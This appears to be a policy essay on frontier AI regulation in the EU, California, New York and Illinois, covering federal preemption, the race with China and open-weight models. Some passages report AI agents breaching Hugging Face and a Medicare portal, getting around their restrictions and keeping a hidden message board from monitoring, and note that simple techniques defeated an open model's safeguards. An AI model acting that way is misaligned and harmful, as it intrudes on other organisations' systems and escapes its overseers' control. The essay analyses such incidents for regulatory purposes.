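Under these rules a simple program that sorts job applications can be high-risk, while a frontier model isn't high-risk until somebody uses it for a listed purpose. ChatGPT was released while legislators were still negotiating, and they added a second set of rules for general-purpose models.

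### Rules for models

The second layer applies to models trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP, according to CSET (2025). Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though free open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk, must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can change the threshold, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months.

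The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so in July 2025 independent experts completed a voluntary code for developers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for models with systemic risk. The developer first writes a framework that divides risks into measurable tiers and describes the safeguards each tier requires. For every model, it must examine at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the results with its tiers. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before going ahead.

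The developer then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models. The report, normally due by the day of release, explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

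Developers therefore decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees some protection in requiring them to define their risk tiers in advance, which makes it harder to loosen their standards just before a launch. A company could still revise its framework, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office. The public learns much less, because developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

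The deadlines for reporting incidents are more exact:

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs only from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. If the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent breached had been European and the breach serious enough, the Code would have given OpenAI five days from the day it found out to report to the authorities. The Code would not have required OpenAI to tell the portal's owner.

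By September 2026 the Code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

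Companies that don't sign the Code of Practice must still obey the Act and prove their compliance another way. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. CSET described this as a "presumption of conformity", but the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act say that codes of practice grant no such presumption. Signing makes supervision simpler and more predictable, but it doesn't protect a company from a fine.

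### The first months of enforcement

The duties on new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. For a company with turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also remove a model from the EU market. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

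The Commission is adding 38 people to the AI Office to do this work, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The Commission is also trying to build Europe's AI industry, so it both promotes and regulates the technology, as the American Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. Most of the frontier AI companies it supervises are American, and President Trump has already accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under a different law.

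In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. Some of these companies may have had only models released before August 2025, which the Act does not require to comply until August 2027. Still, the number of missing summaries suggests that a disclosure rule has little effect without enforcement.

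The AI Office requests information before it opens formal proceedings. If the answers are inadequate, it can test a model itself. In December, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* set out what companies could learn from these requests.

### How the high-risk rules slipped

Opposition to the timetable grew during 2025. In June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, said the EU should pause the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks. American technology companies also lobbied for looser rules, and the American government raised concerns, according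 to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

The Commission had a practical reason to agree. The high-risk requirements are general, so companies need technical standards that specify, for example, how accurate a system must be or what its documentation must contain. These standards were late, and some governments had not set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most*, the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought a delay was inevitable because the original date was practically impossible to meet.

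In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, and no later than a set date for each group of systems. Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the rules could take effect before the standards are ready.

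Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. The amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force on 27 July and left this timetable:

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on particular uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
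| Chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks from generative systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Omnibus therefore delayed the rules on uses of AI and left the duties on frontier models on schedule. It also made the Act stricter in some ways. It added a ban on sexual deepfakes that was not in the Commission's proposal, and it gave the AI Office sole authority over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with the power to inspect premises and impose daily penalties. This spares these companies from dealing with 27 national regulators, but it puts more power in one office.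 The Omnibus requires the office to publish its decisions and let companies see much of the evidence against them.

Firms with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue can submit simpler documentation and face lower maximum fines.

Another provision could help incumbents. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline, it can generally keep selling it without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A firm that launches a hiring program in November 2027 may avoid compliance costs that a competitor launching in January 2028 has to pay. The earlier firm also has a reason not to improve its program, though most AI products change so often that the advantage may not last long.

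### What compliance might cost

The Commission estimated in 2021 that an average high-risk system would cost about €170,000. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these are 5% to 9% of the system's price. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a much higher estimate to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems. That would be 14% to 24% of €170,000, although the two estimates may not cover the same work.

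The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, forecast much higher costs in 2021. It put the total at €31 billion over five years and estimated that a business with revenue of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Most of that would pay for a quality management system, the internal procedures that a provider must use to keep its products compliant.

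Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had misused those figures. A company pays the full cost of a quality system only if it doesn't already have one, and the highest estimate for the other requirements assumes that the company does none of the required work already. A manufacturer of medical devices already has a quality system. But a ten-person start-up that makes hiring software may well not have one, so the high estimate could be too high for the economy as a whole but about right for the firms that critics worry about most.

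The total also depends on how many systems are high-risk. The Commission assumed 5% to 15%. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, examined 106 AI systems used in business. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. A company with an unclear case may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the high-risk rules apply.

### What data protection law did to competition

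Nobody can measure the actual cost of the high-risk rules until they take effect. The closest precedent that economists have studied is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Like the AI Act, it applies to companies of every size in almost every industry and carries large fines.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, affected the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. They recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law took effect. Within a week, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15% for visitors in the EU. This was partly an aim of the law, since fewer companies received people's data. But websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and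 market concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

The 17% is the increase in an index, the sum of vendors' squared market shares, not a gain of 17 percentage points by the largest vendor. Most of the increase occurred among vendors that use personal data and came from the growing shares of Google and Facebook. A website that fears a fine for a vendor's mistakes has good reason to keep the vendor with the most legal resources.

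By the end of 2018, the use of vendors and their concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, except in advertising, which regulators had watched most closely. The study counts how many websites use each vendor, which is an imperfect guide to revenue. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), by Christian Peukert and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites and also found that Google gained market share. Websites outside the law's reach cut back on vendors too, so comparing them with European ones would understate the law's effect.

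The effect on apps looks larger. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, so their disappearance is less worrying than it sounds. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular. Janssen and colleagues used a market model to estimate that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

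That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy. It also depends on how much of the change the GDPR caused. This is hard to establish because developers all over the world sell to Europeans, so there was no comparable group the law didn't affect. Google also changed its own rules in the same period, for example by requiring new apps from August 2018 to support a recent version of Android, which may have discouraged some developers. The law probably drove out many small apps, but the exact share is uncertain.

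### Broad rules or frontier rules

The GDPR studies suggest that the Act's rules for uses of AI could favour large suppliers. A small company that builds hiring software must show that it complies, and its customers have duties of their own. Cautious customers may prefer a large supplier, much as website owners preferred Google. The frontier duties are much less likely to have this effect, since few small companies can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP.

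The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks that the high-risk rules demand too much and that the Omnibus only delayed them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real". That fairly describes the main change, because most companies with a high-risk system will eventually face much the same requirements. The relief for smaller firms is real, but it reduces their paperwork without removing their main duties.

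Defenders of broad rules reply that much harm comes from systems far less advanced than frontier models. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a program that scored applicants for risk. A law that covered only frontier developers, as some American state laws do, would not have covered that program. The Act treats systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Such oversight might not have stopped the Dutch officials, since people were already involved in the decisions and many of them trusted the scores.

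Not all small companies want weaker enforcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had responded with "silence" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, wanted the Commission to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

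The estimates leave out the cost of the postponement itself. For eight months companies knew that the August 2026 deadline would probably move, but the law didn't change until the week before it. Companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than necessary and may have to redo some of the work when the standards appear, while those that waited avoided that expense. More companies may therefore wait as the next deadline, December 2027, approaches.

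## American state laws and the attempts to override them

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so its main rules for frontier developers come from California, New York and Illinois, which have all passed disclosure rules. California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, but the governor vetoed it.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered new versions of those models if the further training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year.

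AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it for anything except training and testing it. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

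SB 1047 would have let developers release models without a licence or an official's approval. The developer would judge the risk, and the attorney general could challenge that judgement in court. The court could award damages and order the company to stop. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the maximum would be $50 million the first time and $150 million after that. The bill also voided contracts that shifted this liability to customers, and it let courts pursue affiliated companies if a developer had structured itself to avoid paying. These provisions would have reduced the problem Shavell described, of companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

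Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

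These objections are hard to reconcile with the law Newsom signed exactly a year later. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so it does not address small, specialised models or take account of the setting in which a model is used. The main change was how much the law requires of the companies it covers.

### What survived in SB 53

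| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to avoid critical harm | The company sets its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed if the company publishes a report by the day of release |
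| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Liability for harm | The attorney general could sue for damages | No new liability |

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it identifies dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using models internally. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of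 the catastrophic risks from internal use. The law protects employees responsible for safety if they report a serious danger or a violation.

The law sets no minimum standard for the framework, but a company that breaks its own framework can face a fine, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A company can also weaken its framework, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The fine is also small, since $1 million is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

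Legislators weakened the bill as a concession to its opponents (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). They removed outside audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The law would have been of little use to Anthropic as a way to burden smaller rivals, because it exempts most of them from the expensive duties.

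### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost most of its strict provisions after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The original version required annual audits and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's main definitions. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

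New York's law still differs from California's. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers must also file a statement and pay a fee before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this is registration rather than licensing. But officials in China turned a filing into a request for permission, so how New York's office uses its broad rule-making power will matter more than the form itself.

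Illinois restored the audit requirement in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that worried Brundage and colleagues.

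The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has good internal controls, but doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could therefore pass. The Act lets state officials see only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general read the full version.

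### The first year of SB 53

The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, so the only experience so far comes from California. The first big test came when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's law, SB 53, did not apply to the breach.

The reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach came nowhere near that. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' hidden message board might qualify, though a lawyer could easily argue that it doesn't.

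SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included the failure of technical controls and behaviour that no user had requested, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It would have made little difference to how fast OpenAI reported the breach, since the company went public a day after realising that its own agents were responsible. But an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were getting around their restrictions, and under a 72-hour deadline the state could have learned of this more than a month before the attack. OpenAI might still have argued that the risk of critical harm had not demonstrably increased. Wiener now says it was a mistake to narrow the law.

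OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security. The rule would require little new work from OpenAI, which had already extended its own monitoring after the breach, and would make its rivals do the same, but it would still close a real gap.

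In a separate dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this complaint because OpenAI's commitments were public, which is how a disclosure rule is meant to work. But outsiders can notice a missing document much more easily than a false one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The public can't request the incident reports either, as CalMatters (2025) points out, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't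 due until 2027.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack a predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, which are legal concepts much older than SB 53. If the state wins, it will have shown that general law can cover conduct the specialised law missed. But a developer can't look up in advance how much testing it must do to avoid creating a public nuisance.

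SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and beyond.

### Regulating the model, the company or the use

All three state laws begin their definitions with training computation. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that training computation is becoming a bad guide to what a model can do. Their example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Its training almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, yet it outperformed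 many frontier models at mathematics and coding because it used more computation to reason about each question.

The amount of computation used to train a model is also hard to calculate. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation a company uses to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a training run that failed. If a model keeps learning after its release, every use of it might count as training. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles only some of these questions. If states answer the rest differently, one state could regulate a model that another does not, and companies could adjust their accounting to stay just below the threshold.

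Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI companies rather than individual models. A law could, for example, apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. Financial regulators already supervise whole companies, because banks and insurers change their products quickly. This approach would also cover dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a rival stealing research secrets.

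This comparison of the triggers uses two hypothetical companies. The first is a start-up with revenue of $10 million that spends $20 million on a specialised model for designing viruses, using 10^24 operations. The second has revenue of $20 billion and spends $10 billion a year on AI research. It trains a flagship model with 5 × 10^26 operations and, separately, a compact reasoning model with 3 × 10^25.

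| Trigger | The start-up's virus model | The giant's flagship | The giant's compact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations, as in SB 1047 and SB 53 | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Company spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Use for a listed purpose, such as hiring | Exempt | Covered only if someone uses it to hire | Covered only if someone uses it to hire |

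The company trigger handles the giant best, because it also covers the compact model. It will also suit small firms better as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years, and an ordinary start-up could cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 guarded against this by covering only models that also exceeded a minimum training cost. Under SB 53, such a start-up would have to publish a short report on each model and report serious incidents, but its low revenue would exempt it from the heavier duties.

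Revenue is a poor measure of size in the AI industry. Under SB 53, a laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and trained one of the world's most capable models would not count as a large developer if it had no sales. A threshold based on research spending would cover it. But a legislature would then have to define research spending, which companies can also reclassify or divide among affiliates, and a carmaker might exceed the threshold by working on self-driving cars.

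None of these triggers covers the virus model, the kind of danger Newsom mentioned in his veto. A regulator could add virus design to a list of regulated uses, but trying to anticipate every danger this way would burden many harmless products. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be better in principle, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early for one because researchers still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them. The legislators who passed SB 53 conceded the gap in its preamble, writing that smaller companies' models might need further legislation.

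A use-based law would also not have covered the breach of Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Such laws often put duties on the developer's customers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to discourage those customers from adopting AI.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

While the states were writing these laws, the federal government tried several times to preempt them, meaning to override them with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this ban from the bill. Opposition to the ban crossed party lines and included many Republican state officials.

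President Trump then tried to override state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The order also threatened to deny states with such laws the money left over from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the law firm Cooley noted in March 2026 that California's and New York's laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted.

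The funding threat shows how an attempt to limit regulation can expand arbitrary power. Congress provided the money to connect homes to the internet, a purpose that has little to do with how a company tests a frontier model. Federal officials would decide which laws were too onerous, and a poor state that depended on the money would feel more pressure than a rich one with the same law. States can sue, and the Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants should relate to the purpose of the grant. But a lawsuit takes time, and a legislature may drop a bill to avoid one.

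The White House kept urging Congress to act, and in June 2026 a draft House bill proposed preempting state AI laws for three years. By December, the idea had lost support. Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the three leading bills to regulate frontier AI would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws.

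### Fifty sets of rules or one

The best argument for preemption is that every extra law adds a fixed cost, which burdens small firms most. If fifty state laws each cost a company $100,000 a year, a start-up with $10 million in annual sales would spend half its revenue on compliance. It might have to hire lawyers before engineers, or stop selling in some states.

This argument applies well to state rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, because a small software company can easily fall under dozens of them. It is much weaker against the three frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. These laws also share a computing threshold and a definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Where they differ, a company can usually follow the strictest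 one, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

A de facto national standard set by three states raises a fair question about democracy, since voters in the other 47 did not choose it. Dougherty (2026) reports an estimate by lawmakers that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, which few developers could afford to leave. California and Illinois themselves apply a version of this argument to their own cities, which they forbid to regulate the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

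A single federal rule would also have drawbacks. The states are now trying different approaches, with audits in Illinois and a rule-making office in New York, and Congress could learn from the results, though they will take time. If the three-year preemption had become law at the end of 2026 and covered the Illinois Act, it would have blocked the first audits, due in 2028. However, states have copied one another so closely that they will test fewer ideas than fifty legislatures working separately might.

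Overriding state laws would also remove a check on Washington. If a federal regulator became too friendly with the industry, or a president told it to leave a favoured company alone, a state could still investigate under its own laws. After the second 737 MAX crash, passengers outside the United States benefited because their regulators didn't wait for the FAA. But state and local governments can also be too restrictive, as when they blocked the finished Shoreham nuclear plant. For AI, letting several states fine a company is less worrying than letting several states block a model, because a block by any one of them might effectively stop a national release.

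Congress could reduce the duplication without banning state laws. The Illinois law already lets a company comply by meeting a federal standard, provided the standard is at least as strict on incident reports and includes equivalent audits. California and New York have similar provisions, but only for incident reports. If Congress set a strong enough standard, a company would follow one set of rules, and the states would keep the power to act if the federal rules were too weak.

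### Whether competition with China leaves room for rules

Supporters of the ten-year moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. Companies have made similar arguments. In 2025 OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. On this view, whichever country leads in AI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage, so any rule that slows American developers endangers national security.

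Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

Abiri points out that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead disappears within months, he argues, it isn't worth a permanent loss of safety. But a short lead can also make delay riskier. A country six months ahead can spend two months on safety reviews and still lead by four, while a country one month ahead would fall behind. Much depends on whether there will be a decisive moment when a lead of a few weeks matters, for instance if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. That would strengthen both the race argument and the case for checking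 the system before it is released.

Abiri's second reply, that good regulation often promotes innovation, goes too far. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, and one of the reviews finds that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. That supports the modest claim that sensible rules needn't do much economic harm, but it doesn't negate the evidence from American reactors or from Europe's data protection law.

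His third reply is more persuasive. Weaker safeguards can help an adversary, who may steal a model or use a public one to design weapons and spread propaganda. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased models from theft, which is useful in a race with China. The law also causes almost no delay, because a company can publish the required report on the day it releases the model. The race argument is much stronger against a licence that takes a year to obtain.

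China's developers have narrowed the gap while their government reviews chatbots before release, which also counts against the idea that a country can't regulate AI and stay in the race. Those reviews are quick, though, and hardly test for dangerous abilities. A stricter American rule could still put American companies at a disadvantage if China did not match it. When each country reasons this way, the result is what Abiri calls mutually assured deregulation, which is the dilemma zone of the race model with governments in place of companies. To avoid it, both countries need to accept similar limits and be able to check that the other is keeping them. California can't negotiate that with Beijing, so the case for federal action is much stronger here than it is on incident reports.

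## Openly released models and the case for resilience

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or alter the model. This spreads the power of AI widely, and nobody can reverse the release. California can fine a developer, and the European Commission can order one to withdraw a model, but neither can do much about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

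### Why nobody can recall a published model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can record what customers do, block criminals and switch the model off. A published model runs on other people's computers, and its developer doesn't know who is using it or for what. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, thought the safeguards of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 might be harder to trick than those of other Chinese open models. But CAISI added that people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well those safeguards do in tests.

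*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why policing the users of open models would be very difficult. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised processors, but running it takes only a few. A government might find every data centre large enough for training, but it would struggle to find every room with a handful of processors. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove that no copy of a model remains, even if every owner agrees to delete it.

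A law can require an open developer to test its model before publication, publish a safety plan and guard the weights until release day. After release, the developer can't monitor users, cut off misuse or withdraw the model. A legislature that wants to require those three things must exempt open models, allow them only below some level of capability, or accept that it is banning them. An exemption encourages companies to publish weights to escape the rules. A capability limit needs a test that predicts what strangers could do after retraining the model. Under a ban, only the companies that keep their models private have full access to them, as Howard warned in 2023.

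### What the law requires of open developers

The EU's AI Act exempts smaller open models from some duties. Providers of free open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation that other providers prepare for regulators and customers, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, open developers have the same duties as closed ones. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw an open model, the order could stop official downloads in Europe but would not affect existing copies.

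California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been stricter, in effect limiting how capable an open model could be. Developers of open models could have met its shutdown requirement, which covered only copies they controlled. But the bill also banned releasing unreasonably risky models, and developers would have had to consider the risk from versions that other people had altered. If a criminal could make a model dangerous with $100,000 of retraining, the original developer would have had to count that risk. Responsibility would have passed to the person retraining the model only if they spent more than $10 million on it.

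SB 53 has no such limit. A developer can publish the weights of any model if it also publishes the required report. The developer must report serious incidents, but it may never hear about them if the model is open. The law exempts companies below a certain revenue only from its heavier duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, overstated this exemption when he wrote that it was complete.

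In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, compared restricting open models, monitoring them and promoting them. It advised the government not to restrict them "at this time" but to collect evidence and prepare to respond quickly. NTIA also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after models with dangerous abilities existed.

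In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. In August the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, after a two-week delay for extra safety tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model had similar abilities to Mythos Preview and that simple techniques often defeated its safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an American government agency also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cybersecurity so far, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

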